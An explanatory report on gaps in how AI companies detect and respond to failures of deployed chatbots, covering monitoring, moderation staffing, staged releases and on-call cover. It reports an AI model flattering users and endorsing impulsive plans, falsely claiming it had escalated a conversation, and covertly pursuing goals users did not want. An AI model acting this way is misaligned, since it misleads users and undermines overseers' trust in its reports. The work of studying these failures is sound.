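# Coverage gaps in human oversight of deployed AI: hours, languages and regions

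## How failures of an AI product are noticed and handled

Companies test chatbots and other AI products before release, but some failures get through. A chatbot may encourage a person's delusion, give a teenager a starvation diet or, if it can act on websites, submit a form that nobody asked it to submit. The public then depends on reactive oversight, which begins after a released system has misbehaved and some signal of the failure has arrived. Someone at the company has to notice the failure, understand it and act.

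How well a company notices and handles failures varies by hour, language and region. It may have few people on duty at night, filters that work poorly in Amharic, or thousands of users in a country where hardly anyone knows how to complain. A coverage gap is a set of hours, a language or a region in which the company is less likely to notice failures or handles them later.

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. The wider definition is more useful for judging oversight, since a company that catches a near miss has found the fault before it hurt anyone.

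### From the harmful event to a working fix

A company learns of a harmful event only when it receives some trace of it, called a signal, such as a filter's score, a complaint or a reporter's email. Large products produce far more signals than anyone can read, and many are trivial or mistaken, so the next step is triage, which means sorting signals by urgency and deciding which to send to a person, which to handle automatically with software and which to close.

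Someone who can read the conversation in its original language then has to work out whether one user is breaking the rules, one user is in danger, or the product has a fault that is affecting many people at once. The right fix depends on which it is. The company can ban an account within minutes of deciding to and change the model's standing instructions in an evening, but returning to an older version may take a day and producing a better model may take months. The last step is to check that the fix worked, which is easy to skip because complaints can die down when a fault has only become milder.

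### Where signals come from

Automated monitoring has the widest coverage. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers. Filters, which are classifiers or models that score conversations or actions for signs of harm, screen inputs and outputs as they happen. Slower, more thorough models then review what the filters flagged, and other monitors periodically check the accumulated logs. This monitoring works at any hour and does not depend on user complaints. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used AI judges to look for misbehaviour across millions of conversations in several languages, and they found some problems that users did not seem to notice.

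Monitoring detects only the kinds of problems it was set up to look for. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Monitoring is also limited to the provider's own service. It does not log what a person does after closing the app, and when another firm builds a product on the model, that firm holds part of the evidence.

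Users know things that no log contains, such as whether the advice was wrong or what happened next. Their reports matter even where monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But users must realise that something is wrong before they can report it, and a user whom the chatbot has flattered or deluded may be delighted with it. Some users may even believe they have already reported the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2025) about a conversation in which ChatGPT's replies included firm assurances that it had escalated the matter inside the company. ChatGPT could not do this, but Adler found the assurances so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained the ability.

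Outsiders (journalists, researchers, police, families) are often the first to see the consequences of a failure, or go looking for one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an outside report on alerts that should have reached parents but did not. Police also report individual cases, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. But outsiders are few, mostly find failures late, and tend to look at famous products in languages they can read.

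### Measuring speed and accuracy

Two intervals measure how quickly a failure is noticed and handled. Time to detection runs from the start of an incident until someone responsible for the product knows of it. Time to response runs from detection until the first action that reduces the harm. The start of an incident can be hard to date when a fault develops gradually over several updates. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for incident reports includes fields for the start, end and detection dates but does not formally define these events.

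A worse problem is that averages of these times include only detected incidents. A company that never hears about failures in Amharic will have no slow Amharic cases in its statistics, and its average may look better as a result.

Two more measures describe accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter or reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a filter flags. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and a filter flags 80 of those and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Of the 278 conversations that reviewers get, 198 are harmless despite the low false alarm rate, because harmless conversations are so much more common.

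Reviewers can count the false alarms by reading their queue, but the queue doesn't show them the filter's recall, because the 20 missed cases are among the 9,722 conversations that nobody opened. A reviewer picking from those at random would have to read nearly 500 on average to find one missed case. A company can therefore know quite precisely how much staff time a filter wastes and still have only a vague idea of how much harm it misses, particularly in a language for which the company has few reviewers.

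### Late cases and lost cases

Suppose a filter flags a conversation at one o'clock on Saturday morning, and the people who read flags work weekdays from nine. The flag waits 56 hours. If the fault behind it harms ten people an hour, it harms another 560 during that wait. The flag is still in the queue on Monday, though, and someone will open it.

If the filter misses a harm because it handles the conversation's language poorly, no case enters the review queue, so hiring more weekend staff would not help. The same is true when a user never reports a harm. A reviewer who cannot read the conversation, or who reads a bad translation, may also wrongly close the case as harmless. Gaps in hours mostly delay the response, or delay detection when a person has to read the signal, while gaps in language and reporting can cause a case to be missed entirely unless an outsider happens to find it.

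A reply that waits until Monday may be useless to someone in immediate danger. A fault in the model itself, however, often appears in many languages at once, so complaints in English lead to a fix for everyone. The failures most likely to go unaddressed are those specific to one language or place, and individual emergencies, for which any general fix would come too late.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

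One well-documented failure was noticed and handled in under a week. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged their impulsive plans. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the details of the users' complaints and the Monday meeting come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

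| Date | What happened | Step in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout | Harm can begin |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes; users start to complain | Signals arrive |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | The company monitors usage and feedback, and by Sunday sees that the behaviour is wrong | Triage and understanding |
| Late Sunday night | It changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | First response |
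| Monday 28 April | It starts a return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours; teams meet to find the cause | Fix |

The fault was detected at most about three days after the first rollout, and the response came within hours. The whole repair took about five days. The two days of monitoring fell on a weekend, but the company still acted on the Sunday night. However, this was close to the easiest possible case for reactive oversight, because the fault was in the default model of one of the world's best-known products, and the most vocal users disliked it at once and mocked it in public. When a user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By 30 April, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem.

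OpenAI had several chances to stop the update before any of this. Its automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users liked the new model and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily. Such approval would give some reassurance about most faults, but it gives almost none about flattery, because people enjoy being flattered.

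OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of this update as an extra reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and the other changes had together weakened the main signal that was holding sycophancy in check. User approval in the A/B tests then helped to hide the problem.

Human testers gave the warning that proved right. Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length and judge how it behaves, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this version felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that against the favourable numbers and launched, a decision it later called wrong. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team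 responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, the company had no way to get what its staff knew to the people deciding on the launch.

The final step, checking the fix, looks like the weakest in this case. After days of blatant sycophancy, OpenAI restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less obviously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. There had been signs of the problem since March, when Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT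 understood them as no person ever had. The milder sycophancy lasted for months, until a less sycophantic default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

### What OpenAI discloses about its routine process

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, describes a mix of automated detection, user reports and human review. The automated tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. A human team "may review" what these tools flag.

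OpenAI explained in its EU transparency report for 2024 that human reviewers typically identify the individual violations that can lead to a user losing an account. Internal experts regularly check the reviewers' work, and human raters periodically check the classifiers' output. An automated system counts each account's violations and sends warnings.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer review process for threats of violence. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and either dismiss it, act on it or pass it on for closer review. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert when the system "and trained human reviewers" detect acute distress. If a reviewer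 has to look at every such case first, as that wording suggests, the speed of the alert depends on which reviewers are on duty.

The moderation page doesn't give the number of reviewers, their working hours or languages, response times or error rates, so it is hard to tell from it how well any of this works. Elsewhere OpenAI has described the group that reviews plans to harm others as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. OpenAI is not unusual in disclosing so little. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found a dedicated procedure for investigating incidents in only about half. Their summaries mention 24-hour support only at Amazon, in the security operations centres that watch for attacks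 on computer systems.

OpenAI publishes spreadsheets for the EU with median times to act, in hours. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If three subcategories have medians of one, two and fifty hours, the category shows two hours, even if nearly all the reports were in the slowest one. The time to act on a report also excludes the period before anyone reported the problem. Counts of actions don't show how many cases were missed. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for its police referrals. Without an estimate of how many cases deserved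 a referral, 200 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

OpenAI says it aims to review user reports as quickly as possible. In September 2025, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested the EU reporting form by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which came after seven days and did not identify the report it answered. The test used a single account, which filed all its reports on one day. Staff may have read the other 19 reports without replying, but a user would have no way of knowing.

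Those 20 reports concerned the chatbot's own answers, and the published process fits them poorly. Nearly every measure on OpenAI's list is an action against a user or a piece of content, such as a warning, a ban or a blocked link. None of these would have fixed GPT-4o in April 2025, when no user had broken a rule. After that episode, the company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, which helps before release. It has published much less about who decides, after release, that many separate complaints amount to a fault in the model.

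EU law may soon lead to more disclosure about ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Outlook Business put the compliance period at four months, which ends at the end of December. Maynard's compilation of reports from services of that size shows that they already disclose how many moderators they have for each language and how accurate their automated tools are in each, including recall.

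## Four views on how to close the gaps

Even if OpenAI publishes how many moderators it has for each language, people will disagree about how many it needs, and some doubt that hiring is the answer. Moderators' unions and digital-rights researchers want qualified people on every shift and in every major language. The big platforms are moving the first review to software. Security engineers care more about limiting the damage a fault can do before anyone understands it. Others want to give outsiders the means to see and report failures, because no company can see everything its product does.

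Most of the public argument about staffing and automation concerns social media, which is a useful but imperfect comparison for chatbots. Moderators judge what strangers post, and other users may see those posts and complain, whereas a chatbot conversation is private and the harmful text may come from the company's own model. The same people are starting to address AI companies too. In UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), an alliance of moderators' unions directed its demands at OpenAI as well as TikTok, Meta and Alphabet.

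### Qualified people on every shift and in every major language

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) makes a detailed case for local knowledge. The researchers spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group. All four are low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training filters. The researchers found that companies often assign moderators from one country to posts from a whole region, so reviewers have to judge dialects they don't speak and make many errors. The errors then spread to the filters, which are trained on reviewers' decisions. If that is right, a company needs people who know the dialect even when it plans to automate most of the work.

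JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, already assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users seem happy with the result, although Elswah and colleagues leave open whether a much larger platform could do the same.

Unions argue that human judgement is irreplaceable in any language. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty workers. The federation argues that AI handles sarcasm, cultural nuance and new kinds of harmful content badly, and that people have to train the models, correct them and step in when they fail. A moderator in Portugal also described evening shifts with more content and fewer colleagues than morning shifts. The moderator complained and was told that this was why the good workers were on in the evening.

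Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, similarly told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that moderators protect the public from what the software misses. A former Meta trainer gave the same warning to Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that an understaffed safety team is a matter of public safety where institutions are weak, because online abuse there has turned into offline persecution very quickly.

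The case for night and weekend cover comes mainly from computer security, where attackers choose when to strike. Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director and now an adviser to the security company Semperis (2025), argues that ransomware gangs exploit reduced staffing on holidays and weekends. Sims (2026) lists round-the-clock monitoring among the recommendations of Sophos, another security company. How far this argument applies to AI products depends on the type of failure. A fraudster trying to misuse a chatbot could well wait until Saturday night, whereas a model's tendency to flatter users doesn't depend on the time. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument because they sell security products or services, just as the unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs.

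Cost is the obvious difficulty. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time people on 40-hour weeks, not counting illness or holidays. One seat in each of 50 languages would take 210 people, and those covering the smaller languages would have nothing to read on many nights. The larger languages produce far more content than any workforce could review. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection.

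Unions reply that the companies can afford more people than they employ. TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, an open letter about more than 400 planned job cuts in London, cites a 40% rise in TikTok's revenue in the UK and Europe and says there is "no proper business case" for the cuts. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) attacked the "hastily developed, immature AI alternatives" in CWU's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* (2025).

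Rising revenue shows that TikTok could afford to keep its moderators, but not that people could review everything, and the more careful advocates don't claim they could. Elswah and colleagues expect platforms to rely increasingly on automation, and ask for tools that native speakers help build and people oversee. Those people would have plenty to do, because if software accounts for 97% of removals, as TikTok's figures indicate, the other 3% is still about 62,000 videos a day.

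### Automated first review, with people for the hard cases

Meta (2026) sets out the opposite plan. Its older methods covered around 80 languages, while its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. The company can also add capacity in any of those languages when it needs to. This matters for coverage gaps because it is hard to find someone at short notice who reads Amharic and will work at three in the morning, while a model costs about the same to run at any hour.

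Meta also argues that software detects things that reviewers miss. For example, its AI identified an account takeover from the combination of a login from a new place, a password change and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless to a person checking the account. Automation also spares people some of the repetitive viewing of graphic material. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on police reports and on appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled. Meta promises to switch to the new systems only once they consistently outperform its current methods.

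Automation's speed is a further advantage for AI products. Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Once responders know what to look for, they may have to find and block thousands of related items within a day, and Microsoft considers automation essential for that.

The large platforms already rely heavily on automated moderation. TikTok told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) that its cuts to moderation jobs were meant to strengthen a global operating model, and that automated technologies were removing 80% of violating content. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta has moved about half of its human review requests to language models and wants to pass 90% for some types of content by the end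 of the year. OpenAI's process for ChatGPT is broadly similar.

TikTok's percentages cover only the videos it removed, so they don't measure recall. A platform could raise its automated share to 100% by dismissing all its moderators, even if its automated systems caught no more violations than before.

Some of Meta's own employees told the Guardian that the change is going badly, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. Users find it harder than before to get these mistakes fixed because only "skeleton teams" remain, some half their former size. One employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed.

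Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. Both accounts could be accurate. If English and a few other large languages supply most of the test cases, the average can improve while results in Tamil get worse. The comparison also depends on how good the human reviewers are. Elswah and colleagues describe moderators who have two weeks' training and work to strict quotas, and they are easier to outperform than qualified people with time to think.

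Automation also depends on the human reviewers it replaces. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Slang and slurs change, so the models will need fresh decisions from people who understand the new terms. Meta says experts will continue to train and evaluate the systems, but it hasn't said how many it will keep in each language.

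### Smaller releases and quick containment

Reviewers and filters can act only on failures they detect, but a company can limit the harm from undetected failures by releasing a model to a small share of users first. Suppose a new model harms one user in 100,000 each day and the company takes three days to find out. The model would harm 3,000 people in that time if all 100 million users had it, but 30 if the company had started with 1% of them.

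Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an analysis of 661 security cases, states that "prevention still beats detection, both in outcomes and in time and effort spent defending." When prevention fails, Microsoft advises responders to contain the damage first, by switching off a feature, adding a filter or slowing access, and to investigate afterwards. The company aims to reduce active harm within the first hour and widen the protection over the next 24 hours, before correcting the model or its filters.

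The order matters more for AI than for ordinary software. An engineer can often trace a conventional bug to a line of code, but a model's bad behaviour may come from a combination of its training data, later adjustments and the user's messages. Investigators may never isolate one cause, so a company that waits for an explanation before acting could wait a very long time. Microsoft also recommends a period of close monitoring after each fix, because a model can answer the same prompt differently at different times.

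Meta uses a mild form of staged release. It first offered its AI assistant to people locked out of their accounts in selected cases in the US and Canada, and planned to add other countries later. An automatic rollback would go further. The company would set a limit before launch, and if flagged conversations or complaints rose past it, the system would restore the previous version without waiting for a meeting on Monday. Similarly, a company with nobody to read Amharic at night could switch off riskier functions, such as acting on websites, for Amharic speakers until it had someone who could respond.

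Staging a release limits rare harms but doesn't make them easier to find, because a small release produces few complaints. If one harmed person in a hundred complains, the full release produces about ten complaints a day, while the 1% release produces one every ten days. A company that hears nothing for a week may take the silence as permission to go ahead. OpenAI did something like a staged release with the GPT-4o update, trying it first on a small share of users, and those users liked it. Starting in North America has a similar flaw, because a fault specific to Amharic would show up only in the last stage, when the company has already decided that the product is safe.

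Supporters can accept that early stages miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues observe that real use produces failures that tests before release cannot anticipate, and Microsoft values fast containment because it gives time to deal with them. That is a fair reply about unforeseen faults, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. Switching features off by language is also uncomfortable, because Amharic speakers would get a worse product due to the company's hiring decisions.

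Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. The US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that competition from companies including TikTok and OpenAI was one reason for Meta to speed up its product reviews. By June 2025, Meta had begun to hand much of its risk assessment of new features to AI, according to heise online.

### Means for outsiders to see and report

Sidhu and colleagues argue that monitoring also has to draw on users, auditors, researchers and bodies that track incidents across the industry, because a company holds only part of the evidence of harm. Public databases also put pressure on companies to keep their own monitoring up to standard.

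Existing incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. A typical entry, the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary and classification of press reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that journalists favour stories that are new, emotive or fatal, and that an incident can take months to reach a database. Mandatory reporting is of limited help in an emergency because the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report, while responders may need to know within hours.

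Their alternative, developed at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, uses conversations that users have already made public. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them, screened and scored the posts for signs that an AI system was covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not want, and removed duplicates. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they found 698 incidents of this or related behaviour. The method needs no permission from AI companies, and it could in principle raise an alarm within minutes. Outside reports have also had an effect before. A case involving the coding company Replit first came to light on X, and the attention forced the company to update its AI agent. But people who post screenshots on X are an unusual group. Many of them use AI professionally, and a teenager in distress is unlikely to publish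 the conversation.

Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports a company agrees to prioritise. Elswah and colleagues found that civil society groups in North Africa fill this role both informally and through official programmes, passing users' complaints to contacts inside the platforms. Researchers can also uncover gaps that no individual user would see. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* describes a study in which academics used disclosures required by EU law to show that millions of people in the EU who use X, LinkedIn or Snapchat had no moderators for their national language. Earlier estimates had mostly relied on leaked documents.

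But none of these outsiders can change a model or take down a post, and companies don't always listen to them. Digital-rights advocates told Elswah and colleagues that platforms were slow to answer their escalations and sometimes didn't answer at all. Layoffs in the teams that used to reply have made a response less certain, and many countries have no strong network of such groups. Outside oversight may therefore be weakest in some of the places where companies have the fewest staff.

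The usual response is to make companies answerable to someone. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, told The Media Leader that social media companies are still "in the business of performative gestures", which suggests that voluntary requests will not be enough. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want their alerts to reach governments and AI safety institutes, which could respond with anything from a meeting with the developer to emergency powers. Elswah and colleagues more modestly ask platforms to explain their decisions to users and to let feedback from users and civil society change the rules.

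### What works together and what competes for money

A company could adopt all four approaches, and each one is weaker alone.

| Approach | Main cost | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People on every shift and in every major language | Wages, training and support | Filters that pick out what to read |
| Automated first review | Development, computing and testing in each language | People who decide hard cases and correct the filters |
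| Staged release and containment | Later launches and missing features | A signal that something is wrong |
| Outside scrutiny | Disclosure and access to data | Staff who read the reports and can act on them |

Human reviewers and automation compete directly for money. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta's shift to automation should save it billions a year, although Meta says the reason is quality. CDT wants both better tools and better-qualified people. That is coherent as a policy, but it would require companies to spend on both while the largest platforms are using tools to replace reviewers.

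Staged release delays revenue and annoys product teams, but it draws on a different budget, so a safety team can argue for it without giving up any reviewers. It also fits well with automated monitoring, since rolling back a release at night requires a trigger that works then.

A company needs staff to read the reports that outside scrutiny produces. OpenAI barely answered the campaigners' test reports from Dublin, and adding a reporting channel without adding staff may only lengthen the queue. Publishing staffing and error rates for each language would still let outsiders check whether the money is better spent on reviewers or filters.

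### The questions of fact in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a company owes to users who bring in little revenue. Much of it is about four questions that evidence could answer.

- Do thinly staffed hours lead to more harm? Security companies have good reason to expect this of attackers. For other failures, a night shift is worth its cost only if a person could do something at 2 a.m. that a filter could not, and if waiting until morning would make the outcome worse.
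- How often do people report harm? Outside scrutiny depends on the answer, and so does any rollback that complaints trigger. If reports are rare, or come mostly from confident English speakers, then a lack of complaints from a region is very weak evidence that the product is working well there.
- Do filters work across languages? Meta's 98% refers to the languages in which its systems can operate, which is a different thing from their recall in each one. If recall holds up in Quechua, much of the case for hiring reviewers in every language falls away. If it collapses there, automation will leave the gap open while appearing to have closed it.
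- Does automated triage remove the human bottleneck or move it? Meta expects software to absorb the repetitive work and leave people with fewer, more important decisions. UNI Global Union expects the remaining cases to be harder and the workload heavier, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring systems can produce more alerts than people can comfortably check. The answer depends on how many cases the software passes on, how long each takes, and whether anyone on duty can read them.

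## Nights, weekends and holidays

When nobody is on duty, the time a signal waits is easy to calculate, but whether the wait does any harm is harder to establish. The best evidence on harm comes from outside AI, from ransomware attacks and hospitals.

### How long a signal waits

Filling one seat for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. If each person is away for six weeks a year, it takes nearly 4.8. Keeping two people on duty, so that nobody has to read suicidal conversations alone at 4 a.m., takes nine or ten.

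Suppose someone reads signals only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. This leaves four weeknight gaps of 14 hours and a weekend gap of 62. A signal that arrives at a random moment has a 62 in 168 chance of falling in the weekend gap, where it will wait 31 hours on average. The weekend therefore adds 11.4 hours (62/168 × 31) to the average wait. The four weeknights add another 2.3, so the average over all signals, including those that arrive during staffed hours, is 13.8 hours. In general, the average wait is half the sum of the squares of the gaps in hours, divided by 168.

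The weekend accounts for 83% of the waiting but only a little over half of the unstaffed hours. More signals arrive during a long gap, and those signals wait longer. Breaking up the longest gap is therefore a much cheaper way to reduce waiting than closing every gap.

| Cover | Staffed hours a week | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 50 | 13.8 hours | 62 hours |
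| The same, plus a quick look at 1 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday | Just over 50 | 6.2 hours | 24 hours |
| Every day, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 70 | 4.1 hours | 14 hours |
| All hours | 168 | None | None |

Day shifts on Saturday and Sunday add 20 staff hours a week, or half a full-time job, and cut the average wait by almost ten hours. Going from there to full cover adds another 98 hours a week, or about two and a half jobs, and removes the remaining four hours of waiting. Even two brief checks of the queue cut the original wait by more than half, provided that whoever checks it can clear it.

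A public holiday on a Monday extends the longest gap, the weekend, from 62 to 86 hours. An office in London that closed at 6 p.m. on Wednesday 24 December 2025 and reopened on Monday the 29th left a gap of 110 hours. Signals arriving during that gap would have waited more than two days on average.

These figures assume that signals arrive evenly through the week, that the reader deals with each one immediately, and that all of them matter equally. The last assumption is the least realistic. For emergencies, the longest wait is a better guide than the average, because the 4.1-hour average gives a spam report the same weight as a person in immediate danger at 9 p.m. who gets no answer until 8 a.m.

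Assuming that problems arrive evenly around the clock is more realistic for a chatbot than for a local shop, whose customers are mostly asleep when its staff are. San Francisco is nine hours behind Berlin, so a San Francisco office open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. covers 5 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Berlin. In Manila, it covers about midnight to mid-morning. The office is closed for nearly all of the working day in the Philippines, so a gap in hours can also be a gap in regional coverage.

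### On-call, and handing work between time zones

Few companies would pay somebody to work through every night in case of a rare fault. Instead, they usually put a named person on call, who must answer an alert within a set time while off shift. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, gives typical limits of five minutes for user-facing or other very urgent services and 30 minutes for the rest. The limits depend on how much downtime is allowed. If a company commits to keeping a service available 99.99% of the time, the service can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so an engineer who takes 20 minutes to reach a laptop is already too late to meet that commitment.

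Google's *On-Call*, from a later book, describes what those limits mean for the engineer on call. With a five-minute limit, the engineer has to stay within arm's reach of a working laptop and cannot travel. With a 30-minute limit, the engineer can run a quick errand. If the backups of a product that hasn't launched are failing, the system only files a ticket to be handled during working hours.

For a company with weekday staff, a 30-minute on-call rule for all other hours would cut the average wait from 13.8 hours to about 20 minutes, but only for signals that set off an alert. Someone has to decide in advance which signals do. Google's book describes how the note-taking company Evernote sorted its alerts into those that wake an engineer, those that can wait until the next business day and those that are only for information. A company with a chatbot would have to make the same decision about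 signals such as a rise in complaints about flattery, which seems able to wait until the next business day when the cause isn't yet known.

On-call cover can also require more people than a permanently staffed seat. Google wants its engineers to spend no more than a quarter of their time on call, and assumes two are on call at once, a primary and a backup. With week-long shifts, that takes eight people at a single site, although they can do other work for most of the month.

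The limit on load is stricter. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing the review, so it allows at most two in a 12-hour shift. The 118 hours a week outside a weekday schedule amount to just under ten such shifts, which limits the load to about 20 incidents. Google counts all alerts with the same cause as one incident, so an on-call engineer can deal with a faulty model update that produces 10,000 flagged conversations. Thirty users in separate crises would count as thirty incidents, which is more than the limit for all 118 hours.

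A reviewer may need only minutes for each of those users, so Google's exact limit doesn't carry over. But nobody can sleep between alerts that arrive every 15 minutes, so a reviewer on call at that rate is effectively working a night shift. On-call works much better for faults in the model than for individual emergencies, which need someone awake and at a desk once there are more than a few per night.

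Google's later chapter describes what happens when teams ignore the limit. One reader had asked for advice about an on-call engineer who got around a hundred alerts in a typical 24-hour shift. Many were ignored, and the real problems were hard to find among them. In a hypothetical example, a team with a budget of two incidents a shift regularly gets five. Its engineers stop the immediate damage, and the team could report excellent response times, but they have no time to find the causes. The same faults come back, and some of the engineers leave.

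Tiredness and stress also affect what people do once they are awake. Google argues that a stressed engineer tends to act on habit instead of thinking the problem through. An engineer who has seen the same alert three times in a week, each time because of a fault in someone else's system, will be strongly tempted to assume that the fourth has the same cause. A reviewer woken at 3 a.m. could easily dismiss an odd conversation as another prank because it resembles last week's. Google bases its argument on general research on stress and on its own experience. This gives good reason to expect worse judgement at night, but Google doesn't show how much worse because it doesn't compare mistakes made by night and by day.

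Google prefers to avoid night work by splitting the team between two sites in distant time zones, with at least six people at each. In *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an experienced practitioner reports that shifts from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. in central Europe and from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. on the US Pacific coast work pretty well, except in the few weeks a year when only one side has changed its clocks. Splitting the work this way requires more coordination. At Google, each engineer sends the next a handover note at the end of a shift, and most teams there give new hires three to nine months to learn the systems before expecting them to be ready for on-call.

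Handing work between time zones covers nights but not weekends. If both offices work only on weekdays, the rota has one 48-hour gap a week, and the average wait is 6.9 hours. One office open ten hours a day, seven days a week, cuts the average wait to 4.1 hours with 70 staffed hours a week instead of 120. The two-office rota is better on weeknights, when there is no wait. Which rota is preferable depends on what kind of failure the company is worried about, and in particular on whether someone is deliberately choosing when it happens.

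### When attackers strike

Ransomware gangs, which break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key, do choose when to attack. Sophos found that 88.1% of the ransomware in its cases was deployed outside business hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, in the victim's local time). Hours outside that window make up about 70% of the week, so the hourly rate of deployments was about three times as high outside business hours as during them. Data theft also took place mostly out of hours (79%), but its hourly rate was only 1.6 times as high.

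Sophos also plotted the start times of 321 attacks of several kinds by hour of the day. The four hours from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m., a sixth of the day, accounted for 37% of the attacks. The four hours with the fewest attacks all fell between 6 a.m. and noon.

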